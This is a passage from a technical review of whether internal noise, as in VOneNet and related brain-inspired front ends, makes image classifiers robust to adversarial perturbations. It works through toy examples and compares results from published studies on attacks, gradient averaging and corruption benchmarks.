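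Adding independent noise with variance 0.25 to both features during training raises their variances to 1.25 and 0.2525, and the best weights become $1/1.25=0.8$ and $0.1/0.2525=0.396$. The mean margin is now 0.84, and each unit of shift in both features lowers the score by only 1.196, so the attacker must shift each feature by 0.70 to cancel the margin.

| Attacker's shift per feature | Trained without noise | Trained with noise, tested without | Trained and tested with noise |
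|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| 0.05 | 90.6% | 83.5% | 80.3% |
| 0.12 | 51.4% | 80.8% | 77.6% |
| 0.20 | 7.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |

Noise had little effect on A, whose mean fell from 1 standard deviation above zero to 0.89. B's mean fell from 2 to 0.2, which made B almost useless. Noise weakens B more because B is faint, not because an attacker could exploit it, so it would also weaken a faint feature that people rely on. Training with noise lowers clean accuracy by 13 points, and the classifier trained without noise still does better against the smallest attack in the table.

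In this example, all the protection comes from training. Leaving the noise on during the test lowers accuracy in every row. But VOneNet and the hearing network were more robust with their noise on, so a linear model doesn't capture everything noise does in them. Some of the difference could come from noise smoothing a jagged decision boundary or interfering with the attacker's calculations.

Independent noise protects less well when a feature is repeated many times, because averaging the copies removes most of the noise. Suppose that B appears in 100 places at once, as a faint texture spread over an image might. Averaging the 100 noisy copies cuts the variance of the noise from 0.25 to 0.0025. B's average then gets a weight of $0.1/0.005=20$, and a shift of only 0.135 per feature cancels the margin, so the noise gives almost no protection against an attacker who can change every value slightly.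 Averaging wouldn't remove the noise if it were the same in all 100 copies.

This may be relevant to a puzzling result from VOneNet, which resisted attacks better with 64 or 128 channels than with the standard 512. With fewer channels, later layers have fewer similar responses to average. But reducing the number of channels also changes which filters are used, so the result doesn't show that reduced averaging caused the improvement.

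### Escaping the noise by amplification

VOneNet adds noise after its first stage, so Bishop's argument applies from that point on. The noise penalises the output's sensitivity to the noisy activity. The output's sensitivity to the pixels also depends on how strongly that activity responds to the pixels, which the noise does not penalise.

When training can change the layers before the noise, it can reduce the penalty without making the network any less sensitive to the image. Those layers can multiply $h$ by a gain $g$, and later layers can divide by $g$ to compensate. Without noise, the network would still compute exactly the same function of the image. With noise of fixed size, the disturbance that reaches the output is $g$ times smaller, and the penalty is $g^2$ times smaller. Training on noisy activity favors this change because it reduces the error.

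In the two-feature example, amplifying B tenfold before the noise has exactly the same effect as 100 copies of B. The noise variance relative to B falls to 0.0025, and the shift that cancels the margin falls from 0.70 to 0.135. The guarantee from smoothing would also shrink if the noise came after a trainable stage, because the radius would then apply to changes in $h$. With a gain of $g$, a pixel change $g$ times smaller would move $h$ the same distance.

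A network can still overcome Poisson-like noise by amplifying its responses, but it needs more gain than it would if the noise had fixed variance. The variance grows in proportion to the response, so amplifying a response by $g$ improves its signal-to-noise ratio by $\sqrt g$ instead of $g$, and a tenfold improvement takes a hundredfold gain.

Fixing the weights before the noise completely prevents the network from raising the signal relative to the noise, since any later amplification applies to both. Limiting each unit's activity is less certain to work, because it is effective only if the allowed range is small relative to the noise. Real neurons have a maximum firing rate, but a cell devoted to a faint feature could still amplify it until it filled the cell's range. With a limit of ±3, which is about the range that A covers, B could still be amplified about 15-fold.

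Amplification might explain why noise helped VOneNet more than it helped a plain ResNet50, though this is a conjecture. The plain network could train the layers before its noise, so it may have learned to make the patterns it needed larger relative to the noise. VOneNet could not do this because its filters are fixed.

The conjecture depends on how Dapello and colleagues rescaled the plain network's activity to the V1 range. They multiplied every activation by one number and added another, but the main text of their 2020 paper doesn't specify whether they chose those numbers once, before training, or updated them as the weights changed. If they chose them once, training could amplify the signal freely. If they kept updating them, training couldn't raise the overall level, but it could still strengthen some channels at the expense of others or devote several channels to the same pattern.

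There is some evidence that the plain network did not completely escape the effects of its noise. The noise made it more robust, and in the 2021 study of network geometry, Dapello and colleagues found that its final responses to perturbed images followed the same pattern as those of the VOneNets. If the network had made its noise negligible, it should have behaved like a network without noise. Measuring its signal-to-noise ratio throughout training would show more directly whether the ratio rises.

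### Small clouds and overlapping clouds

The 2021 study examined activity inside the trained networks for signs of how they resist attack. It treated a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) explains that neural noise moves the point each time the same stimulus appears, so repeated presentations produce a cloud of points whose size and shape depend on the noise. Pictures of many different dogs make a larger cloud, and a network can recognise dogs easily if a flat boundary separates that cloud from the clouds for other objects.

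The main measures were a cloud's width, which combines its radius and number of dimensions, and its capacity. Capacity is the number of clouds per dimension of the space that a flat boundary can reliably divide into two arbitrary groups. It falls as clouds become wider and more tangled. A single point, the narrowest possible cloud, has a capacity of 2.

Dapello and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50, an adversarially trained ResNet50, VOneResNet50, and a version of VOneResNet50 with equally large noise in every unit. They made 50 slightly different adversarial versions of each of 100 ImageNet photographs, using a one-step attack from random starting points. They then followed each photograph's cloud of perturbed responses from layer to layer.

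In the adversarially trained network, the clouds stayed about the same width throughout, so small changes to the image remained small in the later layers. In the standard network, the clouds grew. They also grew in the noisy networks and were highly entangled at the output of the VOneBlock, so by this measure alone the noisy networks seem to have no defence against small changes to the image.

In a network without noise, a clean image always produces the same point, and perturbing the image spreads that point into a cloud. In a noisy network, even a clean image produces a wide cloud. At the output of VOneResNet50's VOneBlock, the clouds for clean images had a capacity of only 0.13. Small perturbations barely changed it, so they spread the responses little further than the noise already had. The later layers removed much of the noise, and the capacity of the clean clouds rose to 0.91 by the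 last layer before classification.

The attacks had been computed separately for each network, which could have biased the comparison. Dapello and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using the same random changes for every network, with the same maximum size as the attacks. The clouds generally grew less than they had under attack, but the differences between the networks were largely the same.

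The researchers tested directly whether the clean and perturbed clouds overlap, since clouds with equal capacity can still be in different places. They trained a linear classifier to tell whether a response at the noisy stage came from the clean or the perturbed version of the same image, then measured its errors on responses left out of training. The classifier made frequent errors when the perturbations were small. As the perturbations grew, the clouds separated and the networks' accuracy fell.

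Overlap between the clouds limits how much a perturbation can reduce accuracy. Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every unit, and a perturbation moves the centre of the cloud by a distance $d$. Given a single response, the best possible test correctly identifies whether it came from the original or the shifted cloud with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$. Later layers can't recover information lost to the noise, so the perturbation can lower the network's chance of a correct answer by at most $2\Phi(d/2\sigma)-1$. That is 4 percentage points if $d=0.1\sigma$, 20 points if $d=0.5\sigma$, and 68 points if $d=2\sigma$. The limit applies to every attack that moves the cloud by that distance.

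But $d$ adds up over all the units. VOneResNet50 has about 1.6 million noisy responses per image, and if a perturbation moves each one by a thousandth of $\sigma$, then $d$ is about $1.27\sigma$ and the possible loss is 47 points. The overlap test also makes the clouds look closer than they are. Before training the linear classifier, Dapello and colleagues reduced the 1.6 million responses to 5,000 random combinations. If the noise is independent and about equally strong in every unit, this shrinks the distance between the clouds by a factor of about 18 relative to the noise. The later layers of the network receive all the responses, so they may still be able to tell the images apart when the reduced clouds overlap.

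The growing clouds are consistent with Bishop's penalty if the noise itself widens them. Without that noise, a network that has learned to be less sensitive should keep its clouds small. In the hearing network, the clouds did resemble those of an adversarially trained network once the noise was off. Dapello and colleagues made that comparison only for hearing, so it is less clear whether the same holds for VOneResNet50.

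### Why an intermediate amount of noise works best

VOneNet's noise level was based on recordings from macaques. No comparable recordings were readily available for the hearing network, so Dapello and colleagues trained several versions with different noise levels and compared them.

The front end of that network models the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that separates sound into frequencies. It passes the recording through 211 filters covering 50 hertz to 10 kilohertz and measures how the strength of each band changes over time. It then compresses loud sounds relative to quiet ones, roughly as the ear does. The result, called a cochleagram, is a grid of 211 by 390 numbers. The network adds Gaussian noise to every number before passing the grid to an ordinary ResNet50. The cochlear filters are fixed, so training can't amplify the signal before the noise is added.

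Noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 gave the best accuracy under attack. At that level, the average value in the grid was 1.1 times the standard deviation of the noise. Halving or doubling the noise made the network less robust. The attack could shift each value of the sound wave by up to 0.001, which is 1% of the recording's average level. But changes to sound that fool a network are often audible, so this experiment tested whether noise helps in a second sense, hearing, not whether it protects against attacks that people can't notice.

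All the hearing networks had trained on speech mixed with background sounds that ranged from much quieter than the speech to much louder. This training alone had not made the network robust, and adding internal noise still helped. Training took about 18 hours with or without internal noise, compared with about 114 hours for adversarial training.

Dapello and colleagues built a small VOneNet for the CIFAR-10 photographs and varied its noise over a wide range to find out why an intermediate level works best. More noise made the network's responses to the clean and perturbed versions of an image overlap more, which protects it from attack. But it also made responses to different classes overlap, so dogs became harder to tell from cats. As the noise increased, clean accuracy fell, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell.

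The two-feature classifier behaves the same way. Against a shift of 0.2 per feature, with the noise on during the test, its accuracy rises from 7.6% without noise to a peak of about 74% at a noise variance of around 0.2, then drops to 71% at a variance of 1 and 64% at a variance of 4. Against a shift of 0.05, accuracy is highest with no noise, so the best level depends on the attack the designer wants to defend against. In this simple case, the decline at high noise comes entirely from leaving the noise on during the test. With it off, accuracy against the 0.2 shift keeps rising towards 78.5% as the training noise increases, because the classifier relies more and more on feature A.

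Dapello and colleagues found no such decline with Poisson-like noise in the small VOneNet. As they raised the ratio of noise variance to response, accuracy under attack improved and then levelled off. They linked this to how the noise varies with each unit's activity. A likely reason is that a silent unit gets no noise, so the pattern of silent and active units survives even when the noise in the active ones is very strong.

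## Does the robustness survive stronger attacks?

The 2020 tests could have overstated VOneNet's robustness, because the perturbations were very small and the network's noise may have stopped the attacks from finding the most harmful ones.

### How noise misleads an attack

In a noisy network, the gradient from a single run is the true gradient plus a random part, which may be larger. Projected gradient descent can then fail to find a harmful perturbation even when one exists within the budget.

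Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to attack networks whose gradients are unreliable for this and other reasons. For noisy networks, the attacker targets the average error over the noise. If $L(x,z)$ is the error on image $x$ when the noise is $z$, then

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_z[L(x,z)]=\mathbb{E}_z[\nabla_x L(x,z)]\approx\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(x,z_i).$$

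Here $k$ is the number of runs that the attacker averages before each step.

The main VOneNet tests averaged 10 gradients per step, which can be too few if the noise is strong enough. Suppose the true gradient at one pixel is a tenth of the standard deviation of its noise. An $L_\infty$ attack uses only the gradient's sign, which is right 54% of the time with a single run, 62% with an average of 10 runs, and 84% with an average of 100. If the attack takes 64 steps of $\varepsilon/32$ each and the true gradient stays the same throughout, the pixel moves an average of only $0.16\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction with one run per step. With 10 runs it moves $0.5\varepsilon$, and with 100 it reaches its limit of $\varepsilon$.

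Athalye and colleagues tested their attacks on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on unreliable gradients, and the attacks broke six completely and one partially. One of the broken defences switched off units at random in every layer, and its designers had tested it only with a single-step attack. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients per step and fixed a numerical fault, which reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Another defence randomly resized and padded ImageNet photographs, and it kept 32.8% accuracy under its designers' strongest attack. The designers had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible, but that attack reduced accuracy to 0%. An adversarially trained network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget of 0.031.

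### A noisy defence that passed the usual checks

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that an attack is failing because of bad gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't fool the network every time.
- Random search finds harmful perturbations where the gradient attack finds none.
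- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The five-point checklist for gradient obfuscation came with a warning that it might not catch every case, but researchers began to treat a defence that showed none of the signs as sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) found a counterexample in parametric noise injection, a defence that sets the strength of its noise through training and had passed all five checks.

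Popovic and colleagues trained ResNet50s adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise. At a budget of 4/255, the network without noise classified 50.9% of images correctly under a 10-step attack. Adding noise to the weights seemed to raise this to 60.6%, but the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5% when the attack averaged 25 gradients per step. They made 16 such comparisons, covering two network designs, two budgets and several forms of noise. In all 16, noise appeared to improve accuracy under the ordinary attack but reduced it under the averaged one.

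A possible reason is that the noise also weakened the attacks used in adversarial training, so the network trained on easier examples. The noisy networks were more accurate on clean images in every comparison, which fits this explanation. This is also a reason for caution about Dapello and colleagues' suggestion that designers could combine the VOneBlock with adversarial training for greater robustness.

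### What the checks on VOneNet rule out

Dapello and colleagues knew about these problems and averaged gradients from the start. The table lists their checks, including the later ones on a subset of 500 images.

| Check | Result | Explanation it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the budget | Accuracy falls steadily to 0% | The attack fails at any budget |
| Raise the number of steps from 1 to 64 | The attack gets stronger, levelling off after about 32 | The gradients contain no useful information |
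| Raise the number of steps to 1,000 | Accuracy falls by another half point | The attack stops too early |
| Average up to 128 gradients per step | Accuracy at 1/255 falls from about 29% to 26% | Noise hides the harmful direction |
| Restart from 5–10 random points | No improvement on the best attack | The attack starts from a bad place |
| Switch the noise off and search along the decision boundary | Nearly the same accuracy as under gradient descent | The quiet network's error is too flat for gradient descent |

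The averaging check is the most informative because parametric noise injection failed it. VOneResNet50's accuracy stopped falling once the attack averaged about 16 gradients per step. Increasing that number from 16 to 128 makes the random part of the averaged gradient 2.8 times smaller, so the attack should have kept improving if noise were still masking much of the harmful direction.

These checks cover three of the five warning signs but don't compare gradient attacks with black-box attacks or random search. With the noise on, the attacks are all variants of projected gradient descent. The checks make it unlikely that the gain at 1/255 is an illusion, but provide little evidence of its size at the larger budgets that other researchers use.

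### VOneNet at the standard budget

Su and Kempe tested the VOneBlock on CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, which is standard for that dataset and eight times the larger $L_\infty$ budget in the main VOneNet tests. They replaced the first of three convolutional layers in a small network with the VOneBlock. Their main attack took 20 steps and averaged 10 gradients at each. They also ran AutoAttack, a suite of white-box and black-box attacks that researchers treat as a minimum test of robustness.

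| Network | Clean images | One-step attack | 20-step attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With VOneBlock | 58.7% | 18.1% | 9.5% | 27.6% |
| With VOneBlock, no noise | 64.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 58.1% | 33.9% | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Under the 20-step attack, the adversarially trained network was more than three times as accurate as the one with the VOneBlock. The two were about equally accurate on clean images, so in this test better clean accuracy did not offset the VOneBlock's weaker robustness. Adversarial training can also do better than 31.5%. The network that kept 47% in the tests by Athalye and colleagues faced nearly the same attack budget, though it was much larger.

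Lucky draws of the noise probably don't fully explain the 9.5%, even though random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. When Su and Kempe put the same noise behind fixed random filters, accuracy under the 20-step attack was only 0.07%. They concluded that the V1 model's robustness is real but slight.

This is consistent with the 2020 results, in which VOneResNet50 already fell nearly to chance on ImageNet at 4/255. But the retest's figures don't carry over to ImageNet, because the network behind the VOneBlock was much smaller and the photographs were only 32 pixels wide.

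### Why the AutoAttack score is too high

AutoAttack should be at least as effective as 20 steps of gradient descent. It was for the adversarially trained network, whose accuracy was 31.5% under gradient descent and 26.2% under AutoAttack. But the network with the VOneBlock had 9.5% accuracy under gradient descent and 27.6% under AutoAttack, so using AutoAttack alone would make the VOneBlock appear slightly better than adversarial training.

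The 27.6% can't be the network's true robustness. Both attacks had the same budget, so every perturbation that the 20-step attack found was also available to AutoAttack. A fair score counts an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. That puts the V1 model at 9.5% at most, and a better attack could lower the figure further.

In their appendix, Su and Kempe explain that they adapted both attacks to the noise. They used AutoAttack's version for random networks, which also averages gradients, so a failure to average can't explain the gap. The reversal appears in all 14 of the noisy networks they tested, including those with other filters and other kinds of noise, and in none of the four without noise. In one network with constant-strength noise, accuracy was 0.01% under the 20-step attack and 7.2% under AutoAttack.

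Su and Kempe don't explain why this happens. An attack that adjusts its steps according to recent progress may be responding to a lucky draw of the noise rather than a real improvement. An attack may also stop once the network misclassifies an image, even though the network classifies the same image correctly on the next run. Dapello and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in 2020. They avoided some of the strongest attacks, which look for the smallest change that causes an error, because success near the decision boundary depends on chance.

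### What randomness alone can and can't do

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concluded that adding randomness rarely helps against an attacker who knows the network's design, unless there is a principled reason for it. Randomized smoothing has such a reason, since its guarantee depends on the noise.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, examined defences that randomly transform the input before the network processes it. Most had too little randomness to withstand even ordinary projected gradient descent. In slides on the work, Gao describes a trade-off between robustness and invariance (giving the same answer whatever the random transformation). A network needs invariance to be accurate, but the more invariant it is, the less the randomness disturbs an attack. Gao adds that randomness still makes black-box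 attacks harder. VOneNet's noise comes after its filters, so these results don't apply to it directly.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, tested whether three defences need fresh randomness. They made each one deterministic by using the same noise on every run, then attacked both versions on CIFAR-10. For randomized smoothing, the two versions were about equally robust once each vote used five or more noisy copies. For a defence that adds noise and then cleans up the image with an energy-based model, the two versions were nearly identical in robustness throughout.

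The third defence cleans up the image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed pattern. Switching among three fixed patterns also gave 88%, so the defence didn't need fresh noise to reach that accuracy. The switching might have helped because a perturbation has to work against all three patterns, or because the attack handled the switching badly.

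Fresh noise also helps an attacker who can try more than once. If a network labels an attacked image correctly with probability $p$ on each run, it gets $N$ runs in a row right with probability $p^N$. At $p=0.9$, that is only 35% after 10 tries. A network with fixed noise gives the same answer every time, so repeating the attack doesn't help. Lucas and colleagues found that repeated attacks made randomized smoothing less robust than its fixed version, even when each answer was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

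This matters for VOneResNet50 because its 51.1% accuracy is an average over single runs, and very different networks could produce the same average. If it classified about half of the attacked images correctly every time and the rest incorrectly every time, its accuracy would stay at 51% however often the attacker tried. But if it had a 51% chance of being right on every image at each try, it would classify only about 3% of the images correctly on all of five tries. VOneResNet50 is probably somewhere between these extremes, and running each attacked image many times would show where.

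### How large the real gain is

The evidence is strongest for the part of VOneNet's gain that remains with its noise off, because then no randomness can mislead the attack. On the six small attacks, this part is at least 13 points of accuracy, and having the noise on during the attack adds at most 17 more. The checks with up to 128 gradients suggest that most of this extra protection is real when the attacker has one try, but it could shrink when the attacker has several.

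The network can withstand changes four times as large as the standard network can, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the standard network can withstand so little.

Current adversarially trained networks do far better. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four of them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with AutoAttack at 4/255. The best was Swin-L, which has 197 million adjustable weights and got 62.3% right under attack and 79.7% on clean images. ConvNeXt-L, which is about the same size, got 60.1% and 78.8%. None of the four relies on noise, so their AutoAttack scores don't have the problem that affected the V1 model's.

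Reznik and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-101, which is a closer match for VOneResNet50 because it is a deeper network of the same family. It got 71.0% right on clean images, against VOneResNet50's 71.7%, and 42.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, a budget at which VOneResNet50 is close to chance. VOneNet has therefore largely lost the advantage on clean images that it had over the adversarially trained network of 2020, though it still takes less compute to train. Its noise protects it against very small perturbations, but it still fails on changes that hardly affect human vision.

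## Does the noise have to resemble the brain's?

VOneNet's filters and Poisson-like noise imitate those of macaque V1, but its noise is independent across units, whereas cortical neurons share some of their noise. Later experiments that changed each of these features separately suggest that, for resisting attacks, matching brain recordings matters less than making the noise strong enough and preventing later layers from averaging it away.

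### Constant noise and Poisson-like noise

Dapello and colleagues tested the Poisson rule in 2021 by training a second VOneResNet50 with Gaussian noise of the same strength in every unit. They set the noise's standard deviation to the units' average response to a set of natural images. Under an $L_\infty$ attack with 64 steps and 8 gradients averaged at each step, this network was only marginally less robust than the original, so they concluded that the noise doesn't need to be Poisson-like. The Gaussian noise may even have been weaker than the Poisson-like noise, since it left the clouds of responses to clean images less tangled at the output of the VOneBlock, with a capacity of 0.27 compared with 0.13.

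Su and Kempe found the opposite on CIFAR-10. The network with the VOneBlock was slightly robust to their 20-step attack at 8/255 with brain-scaled noise, but not with constant noise. They concluded that the noise must both grow with the response and be scaled to V1 firing rates.

Su and Kempe then replaced the VOneBlock with a scattering transform, a standard mathematical tool that uses no brain data. It passes the image through wavelets (short wave patterns at several scales and angles), measures the strength of each response, averages over small regions, and repeats the process. The transform stays fixed during training. They tuned only the size of the noise that follows it, and here constant noise worked best.

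| Noise | V1 filters, clean images | V1 filters, attacked | Wavelets, clean images | Wavelets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 0.9% | 76.4% | 0.0% |
| Constant, standard deviation 0.10 | 63.9% | 0.1% | 56.3% | 20.7% |
| Constant, standard deviation 0.20 | 63.8% | 0.0% | 46.1% | 24.8% |
| Constant, standard deviation 0.35 | 63.0% | 0.0% | 36.0% | 23.0% |
| Variance equal to the response | 63.4% | 0.7% | 58.6% | 4.1% |
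| Scaled to V1 firing rates | 58.7% | 9.5% | not tested | not tested |

The conflict over V1 filters may be due to differences in noise strength. In Su and Kempe's network, a unit with filter output $z$ gets brain-scaled noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.35z+0.07}/0.35$. The 0.07 represents the spontaneous firing of V1 cells, so even a unit with no input gets noise with a standard deviation of 0.76. At the output that corresponds to the average V1 response of 0.324 spikes, the standard deviation is 1.63. The strongest constant noise they tried was 0.35, less than half the brain-scaled minimum.

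The clean accuracies also suggest that the constant noise was too weak to matter. At 0.35, it lowered the V1 network's accuracy on clean images by only 1.4 points, while the brain-scaled noise lowered it by 5.8. In the 2021 network, the constant noise was as large as the average response. Su and Kempe's constant noise was at most half that size, if the CIFAR-10 photographs drive the filters as strongly as the V1 calibration assumes.

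The studies also used different back ends and attack budgets, and at 8/255 even the original VOneNet is close to failing. The choice of photographs is a less likely explanation, because the small VOneNet that Dapello and colleagues built for CIFAR-10 became more robust with constant noise. Su and Kempe could settle this by testing their V1 network with constant noise between 1 and 2.

The same constant noise had a much greater effect after the wavelets, where a standard deviation of 0.35 lowered clean accuracy by 40 points. This could be because the wavelet outputs are smaller, or because there are fewer of them to average. The VOneBlock turns the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image into 524,288 noisy responses, about 171 per value, whereas the scattering transform produces 15,552, about 5 per value. Layers after the scattering transform therefore have far fewer similar responses to average,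 so less of the independent noise can cancel out.

The shape of the noise seems to matter behind the wavelets. Noise with variance equal to the response lowered clean accuracy by 18 points and gave 4.1% accuracy under attack. Constant noise of 0.10 lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount, 20 points, but gave 20.7% under attack. A possible reason is that response-dependent noise leaves quiet units almost undisturbed. A unit with a response of 0.0001 gets noise of only 0.01, so an attacker can make small changes there that the noise doesn't mask from the later layers. Brain-scaled noise doesn't have this weakness, because spontaneous firing gives every unit some noise, but Su and Kempe didn't try it behind the wavelets.

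These results show that a network doesn't need macaque data to gain robustness from noise. The choice of front end still matters, since noise added after fixed random filters gave almost no protection. The wavelets have more in common with V1 than the title of Su and Kempe's paper suggests. Each wavelet is a small patch of stripes, much like a Gabor filter, and measuring the strength of its response is close to what VOneNet's complex cells do.

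### Filters matched to V1

Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira studied the filters without noise in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*. They built two networks with V1-like front ends and ResNet18 back ends. They drew one network's filter settings from measurements of primate V1, and sampled the other's uniformly and independently from the same range. They trained four copies of each on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel-wide photographs in 200 classes, and tested them on 15 types of common corruption.

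Accuracy on corrupted images averaged 23.9% with the V1-matched filters, 21.8% with the evenly drawn ones, and 22.1% for a standard ResNet18. The V1-matched network was more accurate than the evenly drawn one on all 15 types of corruption, and by about one percentage point on clean images. On this test, Gabor filters alone brought no benefit, and the whole gain depended on the mix of filters.

To find out why, the researchers estimated each filter group's influence on the next layer by multiplying the number of filters in the group by their average response and by the average size of the next layer's weights on them. In the evenly drawn version, very small filters with very fine stripes had the most influence. These filters respond strongly but are rare in the V1 data. In the V1-matched version, larger filters with somewhat coarser stripes had the most influence. The next layer gave similar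 weights to similar filters in both networks, so the difference came mainly from the number of filters of each kind.

The paper's title is broader than its experiments can support, because they didn't include adversarial attacks. In the 2020 VOneNet experiments, evenly drawn filters resisted white-box attacks just as well as filters matched to V1. Matching the filters to V1 therefore seems to help with blur, snow and similar corruptions, but not with adversarial perturbations.

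### Noise before V1

Signals from the eye reach V1 through the retina and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and VOneNet leaves out both. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024), in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, added a fixed model of these earlier stages. Its main component is a filter that responds to the contrast between a spot and its surroundings, with weights at distance $r$ from the centre of

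$$w(r)=e^{-r^2/r_c^2}-k\,e^{-r^2/r_s^2}.$$

The first term is a narrow central peak of width $r_c$, and the second subtracts a broader surround of width $r_s$ and relative strength $k$. Other steps adjust for the image's brightness and contrast.

All noise was removed from these networks. On corrupted Tiny ImageNet photographs, a standard ResNet18 averaged 22.0% accuracy, a version with the V1 stage 24.3%, and a version with the retina and thalamus stage 24.7%. A network with both stages, called an EVNet, reached 26.0%, though accuracy on clean images fell from 58.0% to 55.7%. Even without noise, the two stages together therefore improved accuracy on common corruptions more than either did alone.

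A year later the same researchers, Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), added noise to both stages of a larger EVNet, trained on ImageNet with a ResNet50 back end, in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. They made the earlier noise relatively weak because cells in the retina and thalamus respond more consistently than V1 cells, and the variance of their spike counts is below the mean. The combined noise from both stages gives the V1 units a variance equal to their mean, as in VOneNet.

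They then removed one component at a time. When they removed the early noise, they strengthened the V1 noise to keep the total Poisson-like, so this comparison tests the effect of where the noise enters the network. In the table, P cells are the model's colour-sensitive channels, and M cells are its single channel without colour. The attacks use the same small perturbation budgets as the 2020 VOneNet tests.

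| Network | White-box attacks | Common corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 16.4% | 39.1% | 75.4% |
| VOneResNet50 | 50.5% | 40.4% | 72.9% |
| EVNet | 53.8% | 41.9% | 70.5% |
| EVNet, all noise in the V1 stage | 48.5% | 41.9% | 72.6% |
| EVNet without the V1 stage | 51.8% | 42.7% | 71.6% |
| EVNet without P cells | 46.7% | 34.9% | 60.7% |
| EVNet without M cells | 54.0% | 42.2% | 70.3% |
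| EVNet without brightness adjustment | 55.1% | 40.4% | 69.8% |
| EVNet without contrast adjustment | 53.5% | 41.7% | 70.7% |

Moving all the noise to the V1 stage lowered EVNet's accuracy under attack by 5.3 points and left it slightly less robust than VOneResNet50. The retina and thalamus stage therefore improves resistance to attack only when it is noisy. Its benefit for corrupted images was the same wherever the noise was added.

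Early noise may help because later layers can't easily average it away. The retina and thalamus stage has only four channels, which feed hundreds of Gabor filters. If the early noise is independent with variance $\sigma^2$ and the Gabor filters have weights $W$, the noise reaching the V1 stage has covariance $\sigma^2WW^\top$. Filters that cover overlapping parts of the image then share much of their noise, so averaging their outputs removes less of it. Piper and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

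Much of the biological detail made little difference to robustness. EVNet did about as well under attack without its M cells or its contrast adjustment, and slightly better without its brightness adjustment. Removing the entire V1 stage lowered accuracy under attack by only 2 points. Removing the P cells lowered it more, but also took away the network's colour vision and cut clean accuracy by 10 points.

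Like VOneNet, EVNet does poorly at larger perturbation budgets. Its accuracy was 38.8% at a budget of 1/255, compared with 30.4% for VOneResNet50, but only 3.0% at 4/255.

Piper and colleagues also trained their networks on images altered by PRIME, a method that applies many random changes to each photograph. With PRIME, a standard ResNet50 scored 52.6% on corrupted images and EVNet scored 53.2%, so the front end added only 0.6 points. Averaged over 12 attacks, some with much larger budgets, the standard network with PRIME scored 14.3% and EVNet with PRIME scored 30.7%. Varied training images can therefore replace the front end as protection against corruptions, but not against attacks.

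### Noise shaped by perturbations

Preble and colleagues tested whether correlated noise protects a network better than independent noise of the same overall strength.

They built on a hypothesis that Venkatesh and others proposed in 2024 after studying recordings from mouse V1. The hypothesis is that noise is most useful when it is small in directions that separate one class from another and large in directions that don't matter to the task. Analysis of the mouse recordings supported it. Venkatesh and colleagues also shaped a network's noise to match the effect of rotating some images, which helped the network recognise other rotated images.

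Preble and colleagues extended the method to attacks and other changes. They first trained a small network with three convolutional layers and three further layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of grey pictures of clothing, 28 pixels wide, in ten classes. They ran each training image through it in its original form and in a changed form, such as attacked or blurred, and recorded the activity of the second layer. If $x$ is the activity for the original image and $x'$ for the changed one, the noise covariance is

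$$C_{\text{full}}=\mathrm{Cov}(x'-x).$$

The diagonal of this table shows how much the change affects each unit. The other entries show which units it affects together. Preble and colleagues compared three kinds of noise:

- Full noise uses the whole table.
- Diagonal noise keeps each unit's own variance but removes the correlations.
- Unstructured noise has the same variance in every unit and no correlations.

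They scaled all three to the same average variance per unit, froze the layers up to and including the noisy one, and retrained the rest on unaltered images. Freezing the early layers prevents training from amplifying the signal before the noise is added.

Suppose two units each have noise with variance 1, and the correlation between their noise is 0.9. The variance is then 1.9 in the direction where both rise together, and 0.1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls. Without the correlation, it would be 1 in both directions. So full noise, which includes the correlations, is concentrated in the directions in which the change in the image moves the activity, and is weaker in the others.

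Shared noise also remains after averaging over a faint feature that appears in many places, so the feature is harder for an attacker to exploit but also harder for the network to read.

The table shows some of the results on altered test images. The first three rows show attacks with an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.16, or about 41 brightness levels, which is plainly visible. AutoPGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size, and Square is a black-box attack.

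| Change to the image | Full noise | Diagonal noise | Unstructured noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD attack | 33% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| One-step attack | 50% | 39% | 35% | 16% |
| Square attack | 75% | 71% | 59% | 6% |
| Motion blur | 64% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| Rotation | 63% | 31% | 30% | 28% |
| Black square over part of the image | 78% | 48% | 44% | 46% |
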